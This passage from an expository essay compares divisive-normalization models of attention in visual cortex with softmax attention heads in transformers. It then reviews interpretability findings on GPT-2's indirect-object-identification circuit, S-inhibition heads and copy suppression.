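This is a weighted average of the two single responses. A stimulus's own response depends on how its input divides between excitation and inhibition, but its weight in the average depends on their sum. A stimulus that sends strong inhibition and little excitation therefore evokes a weak response but still has a large influence on the response to the pair. Such cases in the recordings led Reynolds and colleagues to treat influence and response as separate variables. An attention head also separates them, since it computes a position's score from that position's key and copies the position's value.

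In the model, attention multiplies the excitatory and inhibitory connections of the attended stimulus by the same factor, $g$. The factor cancels out of the response to that stimulus alone, but the stimulus's weight in the response to the pair rises from $W_1$ to $gW_1$. Attention has to strengthen the inhibition too, because if it strengthened only the excitation, attending to a poor stimulus would increase the neuron's response, but the recorded neurons usually responded less.

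Reynolds and colleagues simulated 100 such neurons with random connection strengths, $g = 5$ and $A = 0.2$. The probe had 52% of the weight without attention, 78% when attention favoured it and 18% when attention favoured the reference, which is close to what they had recorded in V2 and V4. Attention could change the model's response to a lone stimulus only because of the small decay term. In the simulation, it raised this response by 17.5% on average, within the range that earlier experiments had found.

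### The same average in an attention head

For two positions with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ and values $v_1$ and $v_2$, a head's weighted sum of values is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}v_1 + e^{s_2}v_2}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}},$$

which is the cortical formula with $e^{s_i}$ in place of $W_i$ and $v_i$ in place of $y_i$. Multiplying a weight by $g$ corresponds to adding $\ln g$ to a score, because $e^{s+\ln g} = g\,e^{s}$.

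Suppose a neuron fires 60 times per second for a good stimulus and 10 times for a poor one. The circuit produces these rates if $B$ is 100, the good stimulus has connection strengths of 0.6 (excitatory) and 0.4 (inhibitory), and the poor one has 0.1 and 0.9. For the attention head, take two tokens whose value vectors contain 60 and 10 in the same coordinate, and let the bias be $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, so that it multiplies a weight by four. The two systems then compare as follows.

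| Bias | Circuit: $E$ and $I$ | Head: scores | Shares | Result in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 and 1.3 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 35 |
| Towards the 60 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1.39 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 50 |
| Towards the 10 | 1.0 and 4.0 | 0 and 1.39 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 20 |

In both systems, the rival loses some of its share only because the divisor has grown.

The example also allows for mutual suppression across neurons with opposite preferences. A second neuron that fires at 10 for the first neuron's good stimulus and at 60 for its poor one also fires at 35 for the pair, and two coordinates of a head's value vectors would behave the same way. But a head applies the same share to every coordinate of a value, whereas each V4 neuron has its own weights. In the 1999 data, the probe had 82% of the weight in one neuron and 11% in another. A single neuron is therefore more like a whole head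 with a one-number value than like one coordinate of a head's output.

The bias itself also has a reasonably close counterpart. If the query changes by a vector $\delta$, the score of position $j$ changes by $\delta\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, which multiplies the position's weight by

$$e^{\,\delta\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

A single change in the query therefore raises the weight of every position whose key matches the new query, wherever that position is, much like searching a scene for anything red. Treue and Martinez-Trujillo proposed a similar rule for visual cortex, in which attention multiplies a neuron's response by a factor that depends on how well the neuron's preferences match what the animal is attending to.

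### Two further ratio rules

The 1999 equation belongs to a larger family. Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, extended it to a whole population of neurons with different preferred places and features. Each neuron has a stimulus drive $E$, the response it would give without suppression or attention. Attention multiplies this by a gain $g$, and the model then divides by the pooled activity of a broad group of neurons:

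$$R = \frac{gE}{S+\sigma}, \qquad S = \text{the pooled average of } gE .$$

The constant $\sigma$ keeps responses low when the stimulus is faint. Finally, a threshold converts the result into a firing rate.

Because the gain comes before the division, a neuron can respond less when attention strengthens its neighbours, even if no gain is below one. A 2005 model by Boynton applied the gain after the division, so it needed gains below one to produce decreases. A head's query also acts before the softmax divides.

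Reynolds and Heeger wanted to explain why experiments on attention disagreed. For a small stimulus of contrast $c$ and a wide spread of attention, their model reduces to a multiple of $gc/(gc+\sigma)$, where $g$ is the strength of attention. Attention then acts like higher contrast, and its effect vanishes once contrast is high enough for the neuron to saturate. For a large stimulus and narrow attention, the model reduces to a multiple of $gc/(gc+\beta c+\sigma)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of suppression from the unattended surroundings. At high contrast this approaches $g/(g+\beta)$, so if $\beta$ is 1, raising $g$ from 1 to 4 raises the value from 0.5 to 0.8.

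One study of V4 had found only modest effects of attention at high contrast, while another had found an effect that fell from about 80% at low contrast to 20% at high contrast. The second study used larger stimuli relative to the receptive fields, as the model requires. Reynolds and Heeger also had to assume that the monkeys in that study attended more narrowly, which nobody had measured.

Other models keep the division but change the details. Lee and Maunsell's *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses* (2009) assumes that attention works only through normalization, and reproduces the main effects of attention on single neurons. In *Attention operates uniformly throughout the classical receptive field and the surround*, the response to two stimuli is $(L_1+L_2)/(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\sigma)$, where the excitatory drives $L$ depend on what the stimuli are and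 the suppression terms $\alpha$ depend only on their locations. Kınıklıoğlu and Boyaci used the 2009 model to explain their human results, and *Behavioral engagement facilitates auditory neuron responses beyond their receptive fields* adapts it to hearing.

Claus Bundesen's theory of visual attention, from 1990, applies a ratio to the speed of perception. Objects race for places in a visual short-term memory that holds only three or four of them. In the compact form that *Don't words come easy?* uses, object $x$ races at the rate

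$$v_x = C\,\frac{w_x}{\sum_z w_z},$$

where $C$ is the overall processing speed and $w_x$ is the object's attentional weight, which combines sensory evidence with relevance to the task. An object alone on the screen races at the full rate, $C$. If $C$ is 40 per second and two objects have weights of 4 and 1, they race at 32 and 8 per second. Once processing has begun, 50 milliseconds give them an 80% and a 33% chance of entering memory, provided there is room for both.

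*TVA–based assessment of attentional capacities* describes Bundesen's theory as a mathematical formalisation of biased competition. The theory's ratio determines which objects a person is likely to perceive in time, so an object that loses the competition is processed more slowly but may still be perceived. *Attention as a Unitary Concept* points out that extra distractors can therefore delay the perception of a target if they look enough like targets to gain some weight.

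The ratio has a different meaning in the neural version of Bundesen's theory than in the 1999 circuit. *Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli* describes this version, in which an object's weight divided by the sum of the weights is the probability that a neuron represents only that object. With weights of 4 and 1, the neuron from the example would fire at 60 on 80% of trials and at 10 on the rest, which gives the same mean of 50 as in the table.

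A transformer uses the softmax in both ways. Inside an attention head, the softmax shares are weights for blending the values in a single pass. At the output, they are probabilities, and a model that samples its next token picks one candidate and discards the rest. The head is therefore closer to the 1999 circuit, and the output stage is closer to the neural version of Bundesen's theory.

### Competition without connections between the rivals

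Heads in one layer cannot inhibit each other. This is not a strong objection to the comparison, because the 1999 model of biased competition does not require rivals to inhibit each other either. Reynolds and colleagues call it a "simple feedforward competitive neural network". Its two input populations are not connected to each other, and their signals meet only at the recorded neuron.

The model does need each population to inhibit that neuron as well as excite it. If $I$ and $A$ are both zero, the steady state is $BE/E = B$, and the neuron fires at its maximum for any stimulus that excites it. Similarly, every position in a softmax head contributes one term to the weighted sum and another to the divisor.

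The model shows that such a circuit could produce the data, but Reynolds and colleagues warned that the real wiring may differ. If competing neurons in V4 inhibit each other through lateral connections, an attention head lacks the parts that do the suppressing. The mismatch is already clear in the owl's midbrain, where inhibitory neurons carry suppression from one rival to another.

Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani (2024), in *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization*, studied a recurrent circuit whose activity settles at exactly the value that the normalization equation gives. Its excitatory neurons amplify their own activity and drive inhibitory neurons, which turn this amplification down. The paper proves that the resting point is locally stable for all parameters and inputs when each excitatory neuron feeds back only onto itself.

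Feedforward and recurrent wiring can both produce divisive normalization at the steady state, so a good fit to average firing rates cannot show which one the cortex uses. Reynolds and Heeger accordingly call their model "a computational, not a mechanistic, characterization". The cortical average and softmax attention likewise agree in mathematical form, which does not show that they share a mechanism.

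### Where the equations come apart

The softmax has no counterpart to $A$ or $\sigma$. Adding the same number to every score leaves the shares unchanged, so a head's shares sum to one even when no position fits the query. A cortical neuron, by contrast, responds weakly to two faint stimuli in its receptive field. A constant in the divisor is equivalent to one more position with a fixed weight and a value of zero. A head could therefore imitate the cortical equation if its input contained such a position, but the softmax does not supply one.

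Adding a third rival doesn't change the ratio between the first two shares in softmax attention, the 1999 equation without decay, or Bundesen's rule. For example, if two tokens have weights of 4 and 1, their shares are 0.8 and 0.2. A third token with a weight of 5 reduces these to 0.4 and 0.1, but the first share is still four times the second. In a circuit where rivals inhibit each other, a third stimulus that mainly suppressed the strongest one could let the second strongest overtake it. Experiments with three stimuli would therefore be more useful than experiments with pairs for finding out whether cortex follows a ratio rule, but the 1999 experiments used only pairs.

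The two systems differ more clearly in their timing. In the 1999 equation, the firing rate approaches its steady state exponentially, at a speed set by $E+I+A$. But the attended stimulus has extra weight from the start, so the equation doesn't produce a period in which the competing stimuli have equal influence before one dominates. Recordings during visual search show such a period, lasting about 170 milliseconds. To reproduce it, $g$ would have to rise partway through the response.

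Reynolds and Heeger say their model cannot explain the time course of attention. They cite an experiment in which attention had no effect on the first burst of firing after a high-contrast stimulus appeared, and they expect explaining such results to require feedback. Rawat and colleagues' circuit has feedback and settles over time.

A head computes all its shares in one step. Later layers can compute new shares, and information may well accumulate across them. But each layer has its own learned matrices, so a sequence of layers is not one circuit repeating the same interactions until it settles.

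Losing the competition in one head also leaves a token's own residual stream vector unchanged. A share of 0.2 reduces only the token's contribution to that head's output at one position. Another head in the same layer can give the same token a share of 0.9, and every later layer can still read its vector.

The 1999 circuit doesn't weaken its losing input population either. But areas beyond V4 depend largely on responses in which the ignored stimulus already has less influence, whereas later transformer layers can still attend to the token itself. Losing in one head therefore matters much less than losing across the V4 neurons whose receptive fields contain both stimuli.

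### What happens as competitors multiply

A receptive field seldom contains more than a few objects of interest, but a head may have to choose among thousands of tokens. Suppose one relevant token has a score $s$ and each of $n$ background tokens has a score of zero. The relevant token's share is then

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n}.$$

To keep half of the attention against $n$ equally scored background tokens, a token must outscore each of them by $\ln n$, which is 4.6 for a hundred tokens and 9.2 for ten thousand. The cortical equation dilutes attention in the same way. If attention multiplies a stimulus's weight by $g = 5$ and the weights are otherwise equal, the attended stimulus has 83% of the total weight against one rival, 56% against four and about 5% against a hundred. An attention head can overcome this dilution more easily because it exponentiates its scores, so a lead of 9.2 multiplies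 a token's weight by about ten thousand.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, measured this dilution in four working language models. They asked questions that depended on one supporting fact and surrounded the fact with up to about 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. As the text grew, the fact's tokens received less attention, ranked lower by attention weight, and appeared less often among the 64 tokens with the highest weights. The models' loss on the correct answer was higher with the longest background text than with none.

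The cause was not that the models became worse at telling a relevant token from an irrelevant one. In every model, a given background token became less likely to outrank a supporting token as the background grew. There were simply so many more of them that the total number ranked above the fact increased. Mudarisov and colleagues describe this with a simple model. If $K$ of $L$ tokens are useful, and each of the others has a probability $p$ of outscoring the weakest useful one, then the number of top-ranked tokens that a head must keep to retain all the useful ones is on average

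$$K + (L-K)p .$$

With 5 useful tokens among 1,000 and $p = 0.02$, this comes to about 25. With 4,000 tokens and half the error rate, it rises to about 45.

They also tested how many tokens the models needed in practice by keeping only the highest attention weights at every head, layer and position and setting the rest to zero. As the background grew and the supporting fact stayed the same, several models needed considerably more tokens, although the number one model needed changed less and did not rise steadily.

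This result depends on whether the remaining weights are rescaled, which bears directly on the comparison with cortex. In the earlier example, the tokens have values of 60 and 10 and equal shares, so the head's output is 35. Setting the second share to zero lowers the output to $0.5 \times 60 = 30$. If the remaining share is then rescaled to one, the output is 60.

Rescaling corresponds to taking the poor stimulus off the screen, which removes both its excitation and its inhibition. Deletion without rescaling is closer to blocking only the excitatory connections from the poor stimulus. The 1999 formula then gives about 32, because the inhibition remains. In theory, an experimenter can remove a rival's content and its competitive effect separately in both systems. But in an attention head, the recovery after a rival's full removal follows from the definition of the softmax and would occur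 even in an untrained network, so it is not evidence that the model has learned to make rivals compete.

Mudarisov and colleagues found that rescaling could greatly reduce the number of tokens the models needed. Let $M$ be the total share of the kept tokens, $\mu_S$ their average value and $\mu_T$ the average value of the discarded ones. By their algebra, the error in the head's output is $(1-M)\mu_T$ after plain deletion and $(1-M)(\mu_T-\mu_S)$ after rescaling. If the two averages are similar, rescaling removes most of the error, which may explain why the models needed fewer tokens.

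In such cases the discarded tokens mainly maintained the output's usual size, and added little else that the kept tokens did not. Attention shares are therefore limited within one head, but a token that receives some of them does not necessarily contribute a competing answer. The limit applies separately to each head at each position, because each has its own full set of shares.

### Could cortex compute self-attention?

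The formal match would be much more interesting if cortical circuits computed something like everything a head does, including its queries, keys and values. In *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits*, Granier and Senn (2025) propose wiring that would do this using the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with every cortical area. Earlier proposals placed transformer-like computation in the hippocampus and in networks of neurons and astrocytes (brain cells that are not neurons).

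In Granier and Senn's scheme, the thalamus supplies a set of items, which correspond to tokens. Pyramidal cells near the surface of the cortex receive a query at their base and a key at their top, and multiply the two. Their output controls the gain of deeper pyramidal cells, which carry the values. Another group of deep cells adds up the results and sends them to another part of the thalamus. One cortical area corresponds to one attention head.

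They did not use the softmax, which they consider hard to build from neurons because it would require pooling activity across the upper branches of the deep cells. They replaced it with linear attention, which gives item $j$ the share

$$a_j = \frac{\phi(k_j)\cdot\phi(q)}{\sum_m \phi(k_m)\cdot\phi(q)},$$

where $\phi$ makes every entry of the query and key positive. Inhibitory neurons carry out the division. This brings the head closer to the 1999 equation, since the weights are now plain similarities instead of exponentials. It also makes selection less sharp. Similarities of 10 and 1 give the better match 91% of the attention under this rule, but a softmax over scores of 10 and 1 gives it more than 99.9%.

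The exponential may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Reynolds and Heeger note that a firing threshold can make a neuron respond roughly to a power of its input. If normalization acts on positive inputs $c_j$ raised to the power $n$, and $\sigma$ is negligible, then

$$\frac{c_j^{\,n}}{\sum_m c_m^{\,n}} = \frac{e^{\,n\ln c_j}}{\sum_m e^{\,n\ln c_m}} .$$

This is exactly a softmax with scores $n\ln c_j$, and a larger $n$ makes the selection sharper. A brain could therefore get softmax-like shares from ordinary normalization if its neurons carried inputs whose logarithms were useful scores. Whether they do is an empirical question. Varma (2026), in *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition*, proposes divisive normalization for the related task of choosing among discrete categories, but presents the model as a theory of cognitive dynamics, not neural circuits.

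Granier and Senn support their scheme with known anatomy. For example, superficial cells control the gain of deep cells, and the connections between the two groups of deep cells run mainly in the direction the scheme requires. The mouse's whisker area also fits. It has about 33 large columns, each with room for about 33 small ones, and the scheme needs these two numbers to be equal because it compares every item with every other.

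That requirement limits how many items the scheme can handle, because processing $n$ items takes $n^2$ small columns of about 100 neurons each. For 33 items, each head needs roughly 100,000 neurons. For a thousand items, it would need 100 million, about ten times as many as Granier and Senn assume for the entire mouse cortex. If cortex computes self-attention in this way, it does so over a few dozen items at a time, far fewer than a language model handles.

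Learning is also difficult, because the cortical version needs many separate sets of synapses with matching strengths, whereas a transformer applies the same query, key and value matrices at every position. Granier and Senn derive the changes that would train their network, but leave open how synapses could carry them out. They obtain simpler, more local rules by dropping the normalization and letting each small column have its own weights. But the normalization makes the items compete, so the version that is easiest to learn lacks the feature the scheme shares with biased competition.

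The anatomical evidence was available before the proposal, and many circuits could be consistent with it. A stronger test would silence the inhibitory neurons that perform the division while an animal views several items. If the scheme is right, each item's contribution should then stop depending on how well the others match the query. The 1999 model makes a similar prediction about competing stimuli in a receptive field, so this experiment would test the shared divisor. To support self-attention in particular, experimenters would also have to show that superficial cells compare queries with keys, and that changing a query changes which values the deep cells pass on.

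## Heads that steer other heads away from a wrong candidate

In GPT-2 small, some heads change which words other heads attend to by changing those heads' queries. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" became the standard example after Wang and colleagues traced how the model completes it. They called the task indirect object identification because the answer is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink.

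Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

### From the repeated name to the answer

The computation starts at the second "John". Heads that Wang and colleagues call duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John" and write information about its position into the residual stream at the second.

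Induction heads also detect the repeated name, but less directly. An earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "went" contains information about "John". At the second "John", the induction heads match this information and attend to "went". Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated sequence by promoting the token that came next the first time. Here their output indicates that "John" has appeared before, and where.

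Next, at the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (S stands for the subject, "John") put an average of 51% of their attention on the second "John". They copy the information about the repetition to the final position, where later heads use it to compute their queries.

Three name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 then attend from "to" back to the names and copy the name they attend to into the output. On average, 59% of their attention goes to "Mary". Wang and colleagues checked the copying by calculating what each head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

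A name mover would copy "John" as readily as "Mary", so the answer depends on which name it attends to. To find out what controls this, Wang and colleagues used path patching on the name movers' queries, taking the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. The four S-inhibition heads had the largest effect. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The patch did not change the name movers' values, so the S-inhibition heads were changing which name the name movers selected.

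The full circuit has 26 heads, including some that directly lower the logits of names, and on its own it reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference. But the explanation is incomplete. Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do or what the MLPs contribute.

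### Which name, and which place

The S-inhibition heads write a token signal, which identifies the name to avoid ("John"), and a position signal, which identifies the place to avoid, whichever name is there. In the original sentence, both steer the name movers away from the first "John", so Wang and colleagues had to construct other sentences to separate the two signals' effects.

Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". "John" still repeats, but the first "John" is now where "Mary" used to be. If the S-inhibition heads' output from this sentence replaces their output on the original, the token signal is right and the position signal is inverted. Using new names in the original pattern keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant. Making Mary the giver inverts both. The six combinations produced these logit differences,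 where a negative number means that the model preferred "John":

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Position matters more. Inverting it makes the model prefer "John" even when the token signal still marks "John" as the name to avoid, while inverting the token signal alone only halves the logit difference. The two effects roughly add up:

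$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t .$$

$p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three token signals. When both signals were inverted, the name movers attended to the first "John" and copied it.

The position signal seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John". When the patch came from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences, the logit difference barely changed (3.57 instead of 3.56). *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, later built its causal model of the task on these two signals and the same four heads.

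### A second task in a larger model

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the mechanism beyond sentences about two people and a gift. They first found the same circuit in a larger model, GPT-2 medium. They then gave that model questions about coloured objects: on the table there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, so what colour is the pencil? After one solved example, the model always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time.

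The two tasks shared about 78% of their most important heads, but a task about choosing a plausible end year for a war shared only 17% of its components with the names task.

The main difference was the signal that reached the heads copying the answer. In the colour task, another group of heads attended to the second mention of "pencil", in the question, and steered the copying heads towards the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked attention to that word, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colours. A repeated word can therefore direct attention towards or away from an answer, depending on the task.

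The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one, and slightly hurt the model's performance. Merullo and colleagues forced three of them to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy from 49.6% to 81.5%. When they also redirected a head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, accuracy reached 93.7%. The copying heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%.

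The researchers could choose which colours to inhibit only because they knew the right answer. Their experiment shows that the copying heads respond to inhibition in a new task, but it doesn't show that the model can identify what to inhibit. They suspect that information about which object the question concerns arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use, a problem that a second pass through the network might solve.

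### A patch can work for the wrong reason

The model might store position as a single number along one direction in its activations. Researchers test such a hypothesis by patching only that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this test can succeed even when the model does not use the direction.

Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input, $x$. It has three hidden units with the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

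Suppose that $x$ is 1, and a researcher patches in the value from a run where it was 5, along a direction that mixes the first two units equally. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch has used variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit, while the third unit, which carries the input, still has the value 1. The researcher could wrongly conclude from the output that the patched direction is where the network stores its input.

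Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in the names task. Patching one direction in an MLP in layer 8 reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, as if the direction encoded the position of the repeated name. But after they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the MLP's entire activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

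The position signal survived these tests. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average. When they removed the part of this direction that the name movers' queries cannot read, the reduction was still 127.5%. The S-inhibition heads write to this direction, as the original account predicts. The illusion undermines the practice of inferring a mechanism from one successful patch.

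In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) located the signal by a different method. They broke the weights of each inhibition head in GPT-2 small into 64 components, each of which can write along only one line in the residual stream. Usually one or two components accounted for most of the head's connection to a name mover. By replacing a head's output with different points on such a line, they could make the name mover avoid either the first name or the second, whatever the names were. Patching these components between sentences reduced the logit difference by 97.5% but changed the model's answer in only 35% of cases. The illusion is a less likely explanation here because the lines came from the weights, not from a search for whatever changed the output.

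They then tested the model on lists, using prompts that named several objects and repeated all but one. The model had to supply the one that wasn't repeated. Three components together formed a space in which different regions directed the name mover to different items. When the researchers set the signal to the region for the right item, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieved with four.

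At around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented. This is a capacity limit inside a transformer, and it resembles the shared resource in biased competition more closely than attention shares do. But the crowding is among the places the signal can point to, and the experiment does not show that the items weaken one another's representations.

### Avoiding John or finding Mary

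Researchers usually describe the circuit as finding the repeated name and excluding it. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this with sentences in which both names repeat. They inserted "Mary was happy" after the opening clause, so excluding every repeated name would leave no answer. The model still favoured "Mary" by a logit difference of 2.12, which gives "Mary" about 89% of the two names' combined probability.

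The isolated circuit did better than the whole model, with a difference of 2.72. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit. Averaging out everything else had removed the information that "Mary" repeats, so the S-inhibition heads received evidence only against "John". In the whole model, one of these heads divided its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". The simple rule did not fully describe what the circuit's heads do, but a new search on these sentences found all of them again, with some additional connections.

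In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that are easier to interpret, to two versions of the sentence. When "John" came first, the S-inhibition heads carried a feature that amounted to "retrieve the person after 'and'". When "Mary" came first, they carried one for retrieving the central person in the sentence. Both features point towards the right name, which casts doubt on the word "inhibition", although Ge and colleagues caution that an analysis of specific inputs may not generalise.

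With only two names, avoiding the first and selecting the second have the same result, so comparing the names alone cannot distinguish them. The difference is in their effect on the other words. Suppose a name mover gives "Mary" and the first "John" weights of 4 each and all other words a combined weight of 2. Dividing the weight of "John" by four and multiplying the weight of "Mary" by four both make the ratio between the names 4 to 1. But the other words' share, which starts at 20%, rises to 29% in the first case and falls to 9% in the second.

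Newer methods still find the same components. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) identifies duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover heads by decomposing GPT-2 small's weights, and describes the S-inhibition signal as suppressing or promoting some words. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found that the model failed on 93.3% of prompts in which the gift was "the keys", compared with 7.5% of the others. They counted any answer other than the right name as a failure, even if the model still preferred "Mary" to "John", so this result doesn't contradict the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported. It does show that changing the wording can matter much more than the three-step description suggests.

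All of this evidence comes from small 2019 models and others like them. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) cites a finding that circuits in larger language models are denser and harder to isolate. The S-inhibition heads are a well-studied example of what a transformer can learn, but today's leading models may choose names differently.

### How closely this resembles top-down bias

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes the S-inhibition heads as heads that "bias the query" of the name movers. The shared word "bias" is weak evidence of a similarity to biased competition. Interventions provide better evidence that in both systems, a signal from one set of components changes which candidate another set favours. Moore and Armstrong stimulated the frontal eye field and changed how V4 neurons responded to a stimulus at a particular place. Merullo and colleagues supplied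 an artificial position signal and changed which name a name mover selected. Inactivating the frontal eye field impairs selection, and so does patching the S-inhibition heads.

The sources of the signals are less alike. In the monkey search experiments, neurons kept firing in a way that reflected the cue until the array appeared. In the transformer, earlier layers of the same forward pass compute the S-inhibition signal from the sentence that contains the candidates. One could reasonably call this a stimulus-driven bias, since repetition, like novelty, is a property of the input. The colour task counts against this, because a repeated word there steered attention towards the answer. A clearer test would keep the sentence the same and change only the task.

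The S-inhibition heads write only at the final position, so other heads can still read the first "John", which keeps its vector like any token that loses attention. Even in the unaltered model, Wang and colleagues found two heads that attended equally to both names and copied both, and another that favoured the first "John". The closest counterpart to the weakened response in V4 is the name movers' output, which contains less of "John".

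The two names also don't suppress each other, although the suppression affects the choice between them. "John" loses attention because it appears twice, not because evidence for "Mary" weakens it. When both names repeat, the second "Mary" seems to suppress "Mary" too.

### Telling people what to ignore

An attentional template usually specifies what a person is looking for. If the S-inhibition heads really mark what to avoid, a closer human counterpart is a negative template, or template for rejection. *Terms of debate*, a set of consensus definitions for research on distraction, defines this as a representation of features the target is known not to have, which a person may use to reject some distractors. For example, an experimenter might tell someone before a search that the target will not be red.

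*Attenuating the ‘attentional white bear’ effect enhances suppressive attention* describes an influential test by Arita and colleagues. Before each search, participants saw the colour of the target, the colour of some distractors, or a colour that would not appear. The experimenters chose the colours at random from seven, so participants could not infer the target's colour from the distractors'. People responded fastest after a target cue, more slowly after a distractor cue, and slowest after an irrelevant one, so knowing which colour to ignore helped, but less than knowing the target's colour.

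However, the layout of the displays could also explain the benefit. *Inhibition continues to guide search under concurrent visual working memory load* recounts that the distractors of one colour were all on one side and the possible targets were on the other. Participants could have found the side to avoid and then searched the opposite one. The benefit disappeared in later experiments that mixed the two colours together. The names task has the same ambiguity, because ruling out one of only two options also identifies the other.

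Researchers also disagree about whether people avoid the distractors from the start (proactive suppression) or reject them only after the template has drawn attention to them (reactive suppression). *The Rejection Template of Working Memory Operates after Attention Capture* supports the reactive account. In one of its experiments, search took about as long with four distractors that matched the contents of memory as with two, when the number of other items stayed the same. People apparently rejected the matching items as a group.

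Other results also count against direct suppression. *Target templates specify visual, not semantic, features to guide search* cites a finding by Becker and colleagues that negative templates could not guide attention away from simple physical features, and speculates that they may work only for higher-level properties. *Can templates-for-rejection suppress real-world affective objects in visual search?* notes two failures to replicate the benefit, but holds that the effect appears under some conditions.

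The best evidence for early suppression here comes from *Eye movements reveal the contributions of early and late processes of enhancement*. People's first eye movements went to an item in the distractor colour 13.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for an item in a neutral colour. If suppression were reactive, the distractor colour should have drawn more first eye movements, because attention would go to the distractors first. But people can also learn over time to suppress a feature, so this result does not prove that a single instruction can produce early avoidance. In *Distractor avoidance is achieved by active control rather than passive exclusion*, Ma and Abrams (2026) argue for active control in a related debate, but their experiments concern distractors that stand out physically, not ones people are told to ignore.

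Both accounts partly fit GPT-2. The name movers' queries already contain the signal when these heads compute their attention, so the heads do not have to attend to "John" before avoiding it. But the S-inhibition heads put about half of their attention on the second "John" to produce that signal. In reactive suppression, a person attends to the distractor and then turns away from it, whereas in GPT-2 different heads carry out these two steps.

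## Heads that lower the score of a candidate directly

The S-inhibition heads affect the choice between "Mary" and "John" by changing where other heads attend. GPT-2 small also has heads that lower a name's logit directly. Wang and colleagues found two of them in the last two layers and called them negative name movers, because they attend to "Mary", as the name movers do, but lower its logit instead of raising it. "Mary" is the right answer, so it was not obvious why training would produce such heads.

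### Copy suppression in three steps

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found an explanation by studying one of the two heads on ordinary web text. This head is L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero). When the model is given the words "All's fair in love and", the process runs as follows.

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, in this case "love".
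2. L10H7 attends from the last word back to the earlier "love".
3. It writes a vector into the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love".

The model can then continue with "war". Without the head, it predicts "love" again.

The same steps explain the negative name movers. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so L10H7 lowers the logit for "Mary", though not by enough to change the answer. This suppression hurts performance on this task, but it usually helps. On web text, for example, it keeps the model from predicting a second "Adobe" after "easy-to-guess Adobe" when the next word is "passwords".

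To check how typical this is, McDougall and colleagues looked at the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its total benefit to the model. In 80% of the cases they sampled, the same token was among the model's top ten predictions just before the head, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Copy suppression may also explain why some heads do the reverse of induction heads. In a repeated sequence, these heads lower the logit of the token that came next the first time. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on this behaviour and on the names task. Among heads that suppressed the expected token in both, those that suppressed it more strongly in one tended to do so in the other. Researchers who studied only one of the tasks could easily have concluded that the heads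 were specialised for it.

### Evidence from the head's weights

A head's weights determine how well any query matches any key and what the head writes when it attends to a given token. McDougall and colleagues could therefore check the second and third steps for every token in the vocabulary without running the model on text.

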